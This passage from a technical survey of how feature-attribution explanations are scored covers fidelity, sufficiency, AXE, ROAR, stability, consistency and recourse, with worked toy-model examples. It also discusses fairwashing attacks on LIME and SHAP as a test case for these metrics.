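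Formulas also differ in which features they count as "top". *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) ranks features by absolute value, while *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) and Shanklin and colleagues rank them by signed value. For the attribution (5, −6, 1), the top feature is x2 by absolute value and x1 by signed value. Two programs could therefore compute a metric of the same name on different features.

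### Whether the top features preserve the output

Sufficiency keeps the rationale and resets everything else:

SUFF(R) = f(x) − f(x[R]).

A lower sufficiency score is better. Keeping x1 and x2 in the small model but removing x3 gives an output of 6, which is 2 units below the full output, so the sufficiency score is 2.

Researchers need both tests because a feature can be necessary for an output without being sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when two features are both present, and an explanation lists just one of them. Removing that feature brings the output to 0, so comprehensiveness is perfect, but keeping it alone also gives 0, so sufficiency is as bad as it can be. In the earlier model, where either of two features is enough for an output of 1, an explanation that lists one of them has a comprehensiveness of 0 but perfect sufficiency, because keeping that feature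 alone preserves the whole output.

The signed formula gives a better score to an explanation that leaves out evidence against the prediction. For example, if f(x) = 5x1 − 3x2, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, the output is 2. A rationale with only x1 gives an output of 5, so its sufficiency score is 2 − 5 = −3, which is better than the 0 obtained by keeping both features. Using the absolute difference would avoid this.

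Insertion curves start from the baseline, or from a blurred copy of an image, and restore features in order of importance. The faster the output recovers, the better the score. A's ranking gives 0, 4, 6, 8. B ties x1 and x2, and if the software breaks the tie by restoring x2 first, the curve is 0, 2, 6, 8. The average height, by the usual trapezoid rule, then falls from 4.67 to 4. Restoring x2 by itself brings back only 2 because its joint effect also requires x3. The deletion curve is the same for either order, since removing x1 or x2 first lowers the output by 4 units. Insertion and deletion can therefore rank the same features differently when the features interact.

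The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds noise to all features outside the top k and averages the absolute change in output, so a lower score is better. Dai and colleagues call this measure "prediction gap fidelity". They add noise m times for each input and average the gaps between predicted probabilities. The score depends heavily on the amount of noise. If the model hardly reacts to small changes near the input x, every explanation gets a good PGU, even one that ranks the features at random.

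### Agreement with a known answer

A linear model shows its weights, so a researcher can compare an explanation with them directly. Dai and colleagues define ground truth fidelity as

|top(k, φ) ∩ top(k, ω)| / k,

where ω holds the model's weights and top(k, ·) picks the k largest entries. If two of the explanation's top three features are also among the model's top three, the score is 2/3. Both lists have length k, so this one number is the precision and the recall at once. It can't show whether an explanation includes features the model did not use or leaves out ones it did, because with fixed lengths every wrong inclusion is also an omission.

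Rawal and colleagues call this score feature agreement and describe five other comparisons. Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same position in both lists, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two are the rank correlation and the fraction of feature pairs in the same order. If the true weights are (0.7, 0.3) and the explanation is (0.2, 0.6), feature agreement and sign agreement for the top two are both 1, while rank agreement is 0.

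The comparison with weights has a more basic problem, which is that a feature's contribution changes with the input while its weight stays fixed. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the input is (1, 5) and the baseline is all zeros, the features contribute 0.7 and 1.5. Correct Shapley values therefore rank the second feature first, but this ranking is scored as wrong when compared with the weights. Rawal and colleagues object that such tests favour one global explanation over explanations fitted to each input. A simple fix for linear models is to compare the explanation's contributions with the model's, ωi(xi − x′i).

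They also object that rank-based scores barely respond to changes in the model. An explanation with two positive values in the right order gets a perfect score whether the model's weights are (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) or (0.02, 0.01). This is a fair criticism of ranks and signs, although the scores change if the two weights swap order. An error measured on the values would distinguish the three models.

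When the model has no readable weights, researchers can generate examples in which only certain features determine the label, train a model on them, and check whether the explanation finds those features. This test assumes that the model learned to use those features. If another feature is strongly correlated with one of them, the model may rely on that feature instead, and a correct explanation will then fail the test. The same problem arises with photographs when people mark the region that the explanation should highlight. If a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, a correct explanation highlights the water and would score badly against an outline of the boat.

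Researchers can still dispute the right attribution for a model written by hand, even though they know exactly what it computes. For the small model, three reasonable methods give three different attributions. A white-box model provides a clear ground truth about which features it ignores, but it determines a unique set of importance values only if the features do not interact or the researcher has already chosen how to divide joint effects.

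### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

Some methods explain a complex model by fitting a simple one, called a surrogate, that imitates it. LIME, for example, samples artificial points around x and fits a linear model to the outputs there. Fidelity in this case usually means the agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the model's. For a linear surrogate that passes through f(x),

g(z) = f(x) + φ·(z − x),

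the researcher averages some loss, such as (f(z) − g(z))², over points z near x. Setting z = x − I turns this expression into the infidelity formula, so for this type of surrogate the two metrics are identical. A surrogate of another type, such as a small decision tree, has no values to test in this way, and the researcher can count the share of inputs on which it gives the same prediction as the model.

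High agreement shows that the surrogate imitates the model on those inputs, but the two may use different features. A tree that splits on year of birth can perfectly match a model that uses age. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues say correctness will always be high for explanations read from the model's own parameters, as in linear regression, and expect it to be lower for surrogates.

Rawal and colleagues point out that this scoring is circular, because the explanation that minimizes the chosen loss over the chosen neighbourhood gets the best score by definition. With squared loss and Gaussian noise around x, that explanation is LIME, and as the noise shrinks, it becomes the gradient. With a suitable weighting of inputs that mix x's own values with average ones, it is SHAP. A researcher who uses one of these neighbourhoods to compare explanation methods has therefore largely decided in advance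 which method will score best. The results of Yeh and colleagues lead to the same conclusion, but they present them as a strength, since a researcher who knows which perturbations matter can derive the best explanation for them.

With all the formulas in place, they can be matched with the four properties as Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define them.

| Metrics | Good result | Property |
|---|---|---|
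| Infidelity; surrogate agreement | Small error | Correctness of the values, for the chosen perturbations |
| Faithfulness correlation | High correlation | Correctness up to scale |
| Comprehensiveness; deletion; AOPC; PGI | Large change in output | Necessity of the selected features |
| Sufficiency; insertion; PGU | Output preserved or quickly recovered | Sufficiency of the selected features; indirectly, completeness |
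| Agreement with ground truth | Large overlap | Correctness and completeness |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency match correctness and completeness only loosely in places. Correctness requires that the model used the selected features, and the model where either of two features is enough used both, although neither is necessary. A low comprehensiveness score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is wrong. Sufficiency tests completeness only indirectly, because the explanation may omit a feature that the model uses as a backup. The "completeness axiom" that Yeh and colleagues discuss is local accuracy, which is a different property from completeness as used here.

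### A general formula with three choices

The perturbation metrics share a structure that Shanklin and colleagues make explicit. They write the fidelity of an explanation e as

Faith(e) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω).

The comparisons ν are the altered inputs ω that the researcher tests and how often each one occurs. The assessment ℓ scores the model's response to one altered input, and 𝒜 aggregates these scores into a single number, usually their mean.

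| Metric | Comparisons (ν) | Assessment (ℓ) | Aggregation (𝒜) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Chosen random perturbations | Minus the squared error of the implied change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size reset to the baseline | Actual fall paired with the sum of the values | Correlation |
| AOPC | Top-ranked features perturbed, in growing numbers | Fall in output | Mean |
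| PGI | Noise on the top-ranked features | Absolute change | Mean |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored, in growing numbers | Output | Mean |
| PGU | Noise on the remaining features | Minus the absolute change | Mean |

In the reversal between A and B, only the comparisons changed, from single features to pairs to the full set. We used squared error as the assessment and the mean as the aggregation throughout. AOPC and comprehensiveness also differ only in their comparisons.

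Some conditions keep the three parts separate. The researcher must select the altered inputs without using the model's outputs. The assessment may use only the outputs at x and at the altered input. When each comparison gives a single number, a better result on one comparison must not lower the total. The formula must also rank explanations exactly as the original metric does, and it covers only metrics that don't change the model.

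Shanklin and colleagues also construct a case in which a different explanation of the same output scores best on each of three metrics. The model has four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation's rationale is its top two features.

| Explanation | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
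|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first list exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, and it scores best on infidelity. Features 3 and 4 matter little individually, but removing both lowers the output by 19 of the 20 units, so the third list scores best on comprehensiveness. The first list scores worst on sufficiency for the same reason, because keeping only features 1 and 2 means removing 3 and 4. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the metrics can disagree even when the model is monotonic.

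Researchers could interpret such a disagreement in three ways. The first is that they hold rival ideas of what fidelity is, as people do of fairness. The second is that they agree on the quantity but measure it with different errors, in which case better measurement should bring the results together. The third, which Shanklin and colleagues defend, is that fidelity is an incompletely specified requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but testing accuracy requires a definite claim, and an attribution does not supply one. A reader can take the list (4, 4, 2) as a prediction of what happens when each feature is removed on its own, as a ranking, or as a selection of the top two features. Each reading requires a different test, and the list can pass one and fail another.

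This is clearly true in the small model. B's errors on pairs are not measurement noise, so a larger sample would not remove them. They count against B only if someone wanted to know about pairs.

The argument is less secure as a claim about fidelity in general. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics share one idea of accuracy because each compares the model's outputs at x and at altered inputs, but their conditions admit only metrics of that kind. They mention a rival idea, that an explanation is faithful when the model's internal computation runs through it, and a metric based on that idea could not fit the formula. They therefore limit their conclusion to feature attributions and rationales. They also concede that some choices, such as the baseline, may in some settings be a matter of measurement error.

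A fidelity score therefore means little unless it is reported with the comparisons, the assessment and the aggregation used to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that lenders must send to rejected applicants, where the legal purpose of the notice determines some of these choices but not others.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All the perturbation metrics run the model on inputs that nobody collected, some of which could not exist. If a metric resets a patient's number of previous admissions to zero but keeps the date of the last admission, the record contradicts itself. The model never learned from such records, so its output on them may be arbitrary. If the output falls, the researcher cannot tell whether the model relied on the missing feature or reacted to an unrealistic input.

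DFKI's *Helper Functions*, a companion page to the VXAI framework, lists the common replacement values as zero, the mean, random noise, blurring, interpolation from neighbouring values, and values taken from other examples. It warns that the choice can significantly affect both the scores and their interpretation. Using other patients' values for the same feature avoids values that are impossible on their own, but it can still produce impossible combinations. For images, Yeh and colleagues remove whole squares instead of random pixels, because removing random pixels loses very little information when the surrounding pixels remain.

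One remedy is to retrain the model. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest from the training and test examples, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy is lost. The new model is trained on inputs with gaps, so gaps in the test inputs are no longer unlike its training data. But ROAR then tests a different model from the one being explained. If the original relied on one of two features that carry the same information, the retrained model can switch to the other and lose no accuracy, which makes a correct explanation look wrong. Retraining for every explanation method and every number of deleted features also takes a lot of computation. ROAR falls outside the formula of Shanklin and colleagues because it changes the model.

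ROAD ("remove and debias") keeps the original model and improves how it fills in missing pixels. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gap harder to detect. The shape of a detectable gap can reveal the class. For example, if an explanation selects exactly the pixels of a bird, deleting them leaves a bird-shaped hole that a model could still recognize. The method needs features with neighbours, and the columns in a table of patient data don't have neighbours in the same sense.

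F-Fidelity is a compromise between these two approaches. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with randomly masked features, without using any explanation, and then limits the test masks to ones that resemble those used in fine-tuning. One fine-tuned copy can serve for all the explanation methods being compared. The scores are measured on the copy, so they apply to the original only if fine-tuning has not changed which features the model uses.

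### AXE and the use of real neighbours

Rawal and colleagues avoid artificial inputs altogether. Their metric, AXE (for "ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation"), uses only records that are already in the dataset and the model's predictions for them. It starts from three principles for judging local attributions on tabular data:

- **Local contextualization.** The metric should not always prefer the same explanation when the input changes.
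- **Model relativism.** It should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes.
- **On-manifold evaluation.** The score should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. The "manifold" is the region where real data lie.

By their account, comparisons with a ground truth violate the first two principles, for the reasons given above, and PGI and PGU violate the third. AXE is meant to satisfy all three, and it works as follows:

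1. For one input, take the n features with the largest absolute importance.
2. Using only these features, find the k most similar records in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from the model's outputs for those k neighbours.
4. Repeat for every input, and report how often the prediction matches the model's actual output.

Important features should separate the inputs that the model treats differently. Each input gets its own set of features, so the metric doesn't reduce to the accuracy of a single surrogate. An input should not count as its own neighbour, because every explanation would then get a perfect score when k = 1. Researchers can avoid choosing n by computing the score for every n and taking the area under the curve.

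In one example, Rawal and colleagues use four methods to explain a neural network's prediction that a person has diabetes, and the methods disagree about which features are important. With four features and five neighbours, the SHAP explanation scores 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. These scores are for one person, so they illustrate the calculation but do not show which method is better overall.

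Another example compares AXE with PGI. The data form four clusters centred at (±2, ±2), and the model outputs 1 if the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise. For the point (2, 2), an explanation that names the first feature gets an AXE score near 1, and one that names the second gets about 0.5. PGI gives both explanations 0 when the noise is small, because small noise does not move the point across the boundary. With more noise, PGI starts to score the first explanation higher, but more of its artificial points then lie outside the clusters. PGI gives zeros here because the model outputs only 0 or 1. If the model output probabilities, even small noise would usually change them.

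The main experiment concerns fairwashing, in which someone manipulates a model so that its explanations hide discrimination. The attack exploits the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use to produce explanations. The manipulated model decides real cases by a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but behaves differently on inputs that look artificial, so the explanation attributes its decisions to an irrelevant "foil" feature. Rawal and colleagues reproduced this attack in ten settings, using three datasets about credit and crime, and wrote explanations that named either the protected feature or a foil. A good metric should give higher scores to the explanations that name the protected feature.

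AXE scored the correct explanations above the foils in all ten settings, with scores of 0.955 to 1.000 for the correct explanations and 0.680 to 0.765 for the foils. PGI failed in three settings and PGU in seven, and Rawal and colleagues conclude that a model built to fool LIME and SHAP fools these metrics too. The published figures suggest that PGI did worse than this count shows, because the success criterion left out explanations that named a feature that was neither protected nor a foil. In all four settings with the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, PGI scored those explanations higher than the correct ones.

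The experiment was also easy for AXE. The manipulated models used a single feature to decide real cases, so neighbours that share that feature almost always receive the same prediction. The result shows that using real neighbours defeats an attack based on artificial inputs, but it is weaker evidence about models that combine many features.

AXE has a weakness of its own with correlated features, because a feature can predict the model's output without the model using it. If a model uses age and the dataset also contains year of birth, both features lead to practically the same neighbours, so an explanation that names the wrong feature scores as high as one that names the right feature. The problem is less extreme but more common with partly correlated features, such as the number of prescriptions and the number of illnesses. A discriminatory model could escape detection in the same way if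 an innocent-looking feature is closely correlated with the protected one.

The principles of model relativism and on-manifold evaluation can conflict. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply the principles to models that make similar predictions, known as a Rashomon set. They now state model relativism more strongly and want the metric to favour different explanations when two such models work by different internal mechanisms. But the only information AXE gets from a model is its predictions on the dataset. If two models agree on every record, any explanation gets the same AXE score for both, even if one model uses age and the other year of birth. Telling them apart requires an input on which they differ, but in this case every such input would be unrealistic and therefore excluded by on-manifold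 evaluation.

AXE also fits the three-part formula, although Rawal and colleagues do not present it that way. For a single input, the comparisons are the k nearest real records, the assessment is whether the model gives each of them the same output, and the aggregation is a majority vote. In effect, this tests sufficiency by holding the top features roughly constant, letting the others vary as they do among real cases, and checking whether the prediction stays the same. A high score supports the claim that people who resemble this patient on these features usually get the same prediction. An auditor who needs to know what the model would do if only one feature changed still has to alter the input.

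## How stability and continuity are scored

An explanation can do well on fidelity metrics, which compare it with the model, and still look quite different after a small change in one blood test or when someone reruns the software. A doctor who sees one force plot for one patient can't notice this, so a questionnaire about that plot can't reveal it. A metric can, because it can use explanations the doctor never sees. Continuity metrics use explanations of similar inputs, consistency metrics use explanations from repeated runs, and separability metrics use explanations of different inputs.

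### How far an explanation moves

Write φ(x) for the attribution at x, and let z be another input within a distance r of x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input and taking the largest result:

L(x) = max over z of ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖ / ‖x − z‖.

The bars stand for straight-line distance. A value of 2 means the explanation moves up to twice as far as the input. Mathematicians call a limit on this ratio a Lipschitz constant, so the metric is called the local Lipschitz estimate. It compares only nearby inputs because very different patients can reasonably have different explanations.

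Yeh and colleagues leave out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is

SENS(x) = max over z of ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖,

which is never more than r times L(x). The two can behave very differently for neural networks built from ReLU units, which output 0 for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. The gradient of a single unit is 0 on one side of zero and 1 on the other. For two inputs 0.001 apart on either side, the ratio is 1,000, and closer pairs raise it without limit. The maximum sensitivity is 1.

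The small model f(x) = 4x1 + 2x2 + 2·x2·x3 has no such jumps. Suppose x3 rises from 1 to 1.1 while the other two features stay at 1.

| Method | At x | With x3 = 1.1 | Distance moved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 4, 2) | (4, 4.2, 2) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Shapley values | (4, 3, 1) | (4, 3.1, 1.1) | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| Single removal | (4, 4, 2) | (4, 4.2, 2.2) | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Always (4, 3, 1) | (4, 3, 1) | (4, 3, 1) | 0 | 0 |

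The gradient and single removal both give explanation B at x, but their explanations change by different amounts when x changes slightly. Continuity is therefore a property of the method, and one patient's table of importance values is not enough to compute it.

The last row shows a method that returns (4, 3, 1) for every input, so it gets a perfect 0 on both metrics at any radius. For the input (1, 0, 1), the model's output of 4 comes entirely from x1, but the method still assigns 3 to x2 and 1 to x3. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation always scores best on their metric.

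The formulas also require a maximum over pairs of inputs, and the table shows only one pair. That pair is a worst case for the gradient, since no step of length 0.1 changes the gradient by more than 0.2. The Shapley values change more when x1 changes. Raising x1 by 0.1 takes φ1 from 4 to 4.4, a ratio of 4, while the gradient does not change at all. So although the Shapley values are steadier when x3 changes, the gradient is steadier in the worst case. Shapley values are contributions, which grow with the input even where the model is a straight line, whereas a gradient is a rate, so comparing them on continuity is as misleading as comparing them on infidelity.

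When the explanation is a gradient, the model's second derivatives limit how fast it can change. *SAFARI* (2022) uses the square root of the sum of their squares as the limit. In the small model, two of the second derivatives are 2 and the rest are 0, which gives √8, or about 2.8. The true maximum is 2, so the limit is valid but higher than necessary.

Most explanation methods do not permit an exact calculation, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst neighbour with an optimizer. They limited it to 200 function calls, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a neural network varied considerably between close neighbours. Across the experiments, methods that perturb the input were less stable than gradient-based ones, although all had problems. In one case, the classifier gave "bull mastiff"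 a probability of 0.7308 for one photograph of a dog and 0.7307 for another that looked almost identical, yet the saliency maps were very different.

Part of the instability of LIME and SHAP may come from random sampling rather than the change in input. If explanations from two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.05, this noise alone gives a ratio of explanation change to input change of 5 for inputs 0.01 apart. To measure continuity, researchers should average over many runs or use the same random samples for both inputs.

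### Change relative to the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that these metrics assume the model behaves the same way on similar inputs. They trained a small neural network on data arranged in circles and examined neighbours of a point that all received the same prediction. In the network's hidden layer, some of those neighbours were far from the point and close to points of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change when the model reaches the same answer in a different way.

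Their three metrics have the same numerator, the relative change in the explanation:

‖(φ(x) − φ(z)) / φ(x)‖,

where the division is done separately for each feature. They differ in the denominator, and each takes the largest value over nearby inputs with the same predicted class.

| Metric | Denominator | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Relative change in the input | Inputs and explanations |
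| Relative representation stability | Relative change in the model's internal values | Access to the inside of the model |
| Relative output stability | Change in the model's raw output scores | Outputs only |

Higher values mean less stability, despite the names. The published formulas set a small minimum value for the denominator to prevent division by zero, but they have no such protection in the numerator, which also divides by importance values. If an importance value is exactly zero, which is correct for a feature the model ignores, the score is undefined unless the software handles that case.

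Using relative changes reverses the ranking for the small model. When x3 rises by 10%, the gradient's value for x2 rises by 5% and its other values stay the same, so the relative input stability for this pair is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The Shapley value for x3 rises by 10% and the one for x2 by 3.3%, which gives 1.05. The gradient moved more than the Shapley values by the plain ratio but about half as much by the relative one, because a change of 0.1 in a value of 1 is proportionally larger than a change of 0.2 in a value of 4. The model's output rises by 0.2, from 8 to 8.2, so the relative output stability is 0.25 for the gradient and 0.53 for the Shapley values.

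Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on data about credit, bail and income, using 100 test inputs per dataset and 50 perturbed copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable by the representation and output metrics. Input stability scores were lower than the other two, but because the denominators measure different things, we can learn little about the explanations from this gap.

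They also proved that input stability is at most representation stability multiplied by a constant that depends on how strongly the network's first layers amplify changes. On average, this limit was 233% above the measured value, so it helps little in choosing between methods with similar scores.

### Choices that change the score

DFKI's catalogue of metrics lists many other versions, which differ mainly in what counts as a similar input and a similar explanation. Some compare an input with every point within a fixed radius, and others compare it with its nearest neighbours in the dataset. A small continuous change has no meaning for categories such as the type of criminal charge, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared real defendants in the COMPAS data, drawing neighbours from a test set of about 600 people. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but a person with no close neighbour in the data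 gets no score.

The ratio also depends on the units of each feature. If a dataset records age in decades instead of years, a difference of five years becomes 0.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values stay the same, so the ratio for a change in age becomes ten times as large. Researchers usually standardize the features first, which removes the dependence on units but also determines how many years of age count as much as one point of blood pressure.

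Metrics based on ranks or on the overlap of the top k features do not depend on the units of the importance values. When x3 rises to 1.1, the order of the Shapley values does not change, so the rank correlation is 1. The gradient has a tie between x1 and x2 at x. Its values are (4, 3.8, 2) with x3 at 0.9 and (4, 4.2, 2) with x3 at 1.1, so the top feature changes from x1 to x2 and the overlap for k = 1 is 0, even though no value moved by more than 0.4. A large change can also leave every rank the same, as when (4, 3, 1) becomes (40, 3, 1). If readers see only the three most important features, the overlap of those three is the relevant measure, but a reader of a force plot also sees the lengths of the bars.

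The last choice is whether the model must give both inputs the same prediction. Agarwal and colleagues require this. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's formula does not, although they describe changes too slight to alter the prediction much. Suppose the small model flags every patient with a score of at least 8.1. The patient at x scores 8 and a patient with x3 = 1.1 scores 8.2, so a metric that requires matching predictions leaves out this pair. Yet these two patients have good reason to compare their explanations, because they are nearly identical and receive different decisions.

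Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of their ratio is ideal for every purpose, and they use it only to compare methods. In the small model, for example, the Shapley value for x1 has a ratio of 4 because the coefficient of x1 is 4, so a lower ratio would mean the method had described the model wrongly.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Consistency is simpler to define because the input stays the same. The researcher runs the method several times and averages the similarity of the results:

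consistency = mean of Sim(φ, φ*),

where φ is the explanation being scored and φ* is the result of another run. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, use this score in a system that withholds a prediction when its explanation is poor. They take the Pearson correlation as the similarity and average it over ten runs. An exact Shapley calculation always scores 1.

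Two explanations can be highly correlated and still differ in a way that readers would notice. Suppose one run returns importance scores of (4, 3, 1) for three features and another returns (3.4, 3.6, 1). Both sets add up to 8, and their correlation is 0.92, but the first feature is the most important in one run and the second feature is in the other.

Each run of LIME fits a linear model to new artificial records, using only p selected features, so both the selected features and their coefficients can change between runs. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) measures each kind of change with a separate index.

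The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares every pair of runs and averages the share of the p features that the two runs have in common. If three runs select {x1, x2}, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, the shares are 1, ½ and ½, so the VSI is 67 out of 100.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how consistent coefficients are across runs. For each feature, it computes a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient in every run that selected the feature. The feature's score is the share of pairs of intervals that overlap, and the CSI is the average score over all features.

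Overlap is a lenient test. Intervals of 2 ± 3 and 6 ± 3 overlap, although one coefficient is three times the other. If the intervals from two runs are accurate and equally wide, they overlap more than 99% of the time, whatever their width. Coefficients can therefore differ substantially between runs even when the CSI is high, but a low CSI does show that the runs differ by more than their margins of error can explain.

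Visani and colleagues applied the indices to a credit model trained on data from Italian lenders. They ran LIME ten times for one customer whom the model had correctly classified as a good payer, and kept seven features. With suitable settings, the features and coefficients were stable, and the most important features were the customer's credit score and the number of months with unpaid instalments. With a badly chosen neighbourhood size and penalty on the coefficients, each run gave a different explanation, which a lender who ran LIME only once would not have noticed.

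Consistent LIME explanations may still be far from the model's actual behavior. Consistency is also easy to fake, because fixing the random seed makes every run identical and gives a perfect score on any of these metrics without reducing the explanation's error. *OptiLIME* (2020) addresses the first problem by searching for the most stable setting among those that still fit the model well near x, as measured by R².

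Other researchers retrain the model as well. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, train several networks, each on a dataset with a different part left out. For each image, they compare the explanation from a network that did not see the image in training with one from a network that did. If both networks classify it correctly, the explanations should be similar, and the score, called MeGe, is

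1 / (1 + average distance between the explanations).

A score that compares explanations from two networks depends on the networks as well as the explanation method. Two networks can reach the same correct answer by using different features, and accurate explanations would then differ. Fel and colleagues found that networks whose outputs cannot change by more than their inputs do scored higher than other networks of similar accuracy. Some instability therefore comes from the model, and a better explanation method cannot remove it.

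### Different explanations for different inputs

The constant explanation (4, 3, 1) also has perfect consistency. It fails on separability, but few metrics measure that property. The simplest is the fraction of explanations that are distinct. For 100 different patients, the constant method returns only one distinct list, so it scores 1/100, the lowest possible score.

With exact numbers, this fraction is too easy to raise, because adding a little random noise to the constant list makes every explanation distinct without making any more informative. The fraction can also penalize a correct explanation. In the small model, x3 has no effect when x2 is 0, so the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both have the Shapley values (4, 0, 0). A strict rule that different inputs must have different explanations would count this as a fault.

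One alternative in DFKI's catalogue, from a 2020 paper by Fan and others, compares how similar explanations are for nearby inputs with how similar they are for distant ones. A useful method should give more similar explanations for nearby inputs. A method that gives every input the same explanation shows no difference between the two groups, and random explanations can't score well either, so the metric measures continuity and separability together.

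Fel and colleagues do something similar with predictions. When one of their retrained networks classifies an image correctly and another gets it wrong, the two explanations should differ, since the same reasons cannot account for contradictory answers. Their second score, ReCo, measures how well a single threshold on the distance between explanations separates these pairs from pairs in which both networks are right. The constant explanation has a perfect MeGe of 1, but all its distances are 0, so no threshold can separate the two kinds of pairs.

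### Models that change sharply

A readmission model might use blood pressure for patients under 65 and the number of previous visits for everyone else. Two patients with otherwise identical records, one a week short of 65 and the other a week past it, then have different true explanations. A continuity metric gives a method that reports this difference a lower score than one that blends the two rules. A higher continuity score therefore doesn't always mean a better explanation, and a low score can result from the model rather than the explanation method.

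Yeh and colleagues accept part of this objection, since explanations of a sensitive model may have to be sensitive too. But they also show that an explanation much more sensitive than the model must have high infidelity at some nearby input. This suggests comparing the explanation's sensitivity with the model's instead of with zero, as Agarwal and colleagues do with their output metric. However, the constant explanation still scores 0 on that metric because the numerator is always 0.

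Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Their example is an image classifier that relies on the object and also on background noise that matters for only some images. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see the noise in the explanation. They argue that for someone who wants to understand both the model and the subject it was trained on, the explanation should focus on the features the model uses consistently, and so should be even more stable than the model. But such an explanation leaves out part of what determined the output. If the omitted part is a patient's sex or race, the explanation would mislead the reader about how the model made its decision.

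### Explanations that people can act on

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change to be accepted, which the literature calls recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that providing recourse can conflict with continuity, whichever explanation method is used.

Recourse sensitivity treats an attribution as a direction for changing an applicant's features. A positive value means she should raise the feature, and a negative one means she should lower it. She can move at most a distance δ and needs a gain of at least τ. An attribution method is "recourse sensitive" if, for every person who can gain at least τ within distance δ, the attribution points towards a change that achieves this. The length of the attribution does not matter, and it may point anywhere for people who cannot achieve the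 required gain.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- δ is greater than zero, and people may change any features, at most k of them, or only move in certain directions.
- The benefit depends only on the model's output before and after the change.
- From some starting output, there is another output that would satisfy the person, while staying put would not.
- The possible inputs include a straight line longer than δ along which people are free to move.

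Under these conditions, there is always some continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

The function f(x) = x², with one feature, illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose people can move by up to 2 and want to raise the output by at least 1. Someone at x = 1 must go right, because going left by 2 only leads to −1, where the output is the same, and by symmetry someone at x = −1 must go left. Between −0.75 and 0.75, either direction works. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75, so if it is continuous, it must equal 0 somewhere in between. An attribution of 0 gives no direction, even though a person at that point could succeed by moving either way.

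SmoothGrad, for example, gives 2x for this model. This is continuous, but it equals 0 at x = 0 and so gives no advice to a person there. A method that returns −1 below zero and 1 from zero upwards always gives usable advice. With a radius of 0.1, its maximum sensitivity is 0 for most people and 2 for those close to zero. Averaged over the population, it would look almost perfectly continuous, although some people would receive the opposite advice to their nearest neighbours.

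Fokkema and colleagues also tested existing explanation methods on a model that accepts a profile picture if the person's brightness differs enough from that of the background. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all produced flat maps. Following them would not have changed the output, although the picture would have been accepted with a darker background.

The theorem does not cover every model. For a yes-or-no decision without constraints, pointing to the nearest accepted input is both continuous and recourse sensitive if the set of accepted inputs is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays within it. Linear models meet this condition, but a lender that accepts anyone with either a high income or low debt does not. If an applicant is equally far from both thresholds, a tiny change in her record can switch the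 nearest route to acceptance between raising her income and reducing her debt.

Where recourse and continuity conflict, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first. They suggest giving people a set of options instead of one, so that an applicant near the point where the recommendation changes sees both routes, as do applicants similar to her. They refer to existing mathematics for the details of measuring continuity for such sets.

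The theorem assumes that importance values are read as advice on how to change the input. A Shapley value compares the input with a baseline and was not designed to give that advice, so the theorem does not affect a hospital that uses Shapley values only to see which facts counted. The result matters most for continuity scores on explanations meant to help people change a decision, where a perfect score could mean that some people receive no advice.

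### Why continuity is still useful

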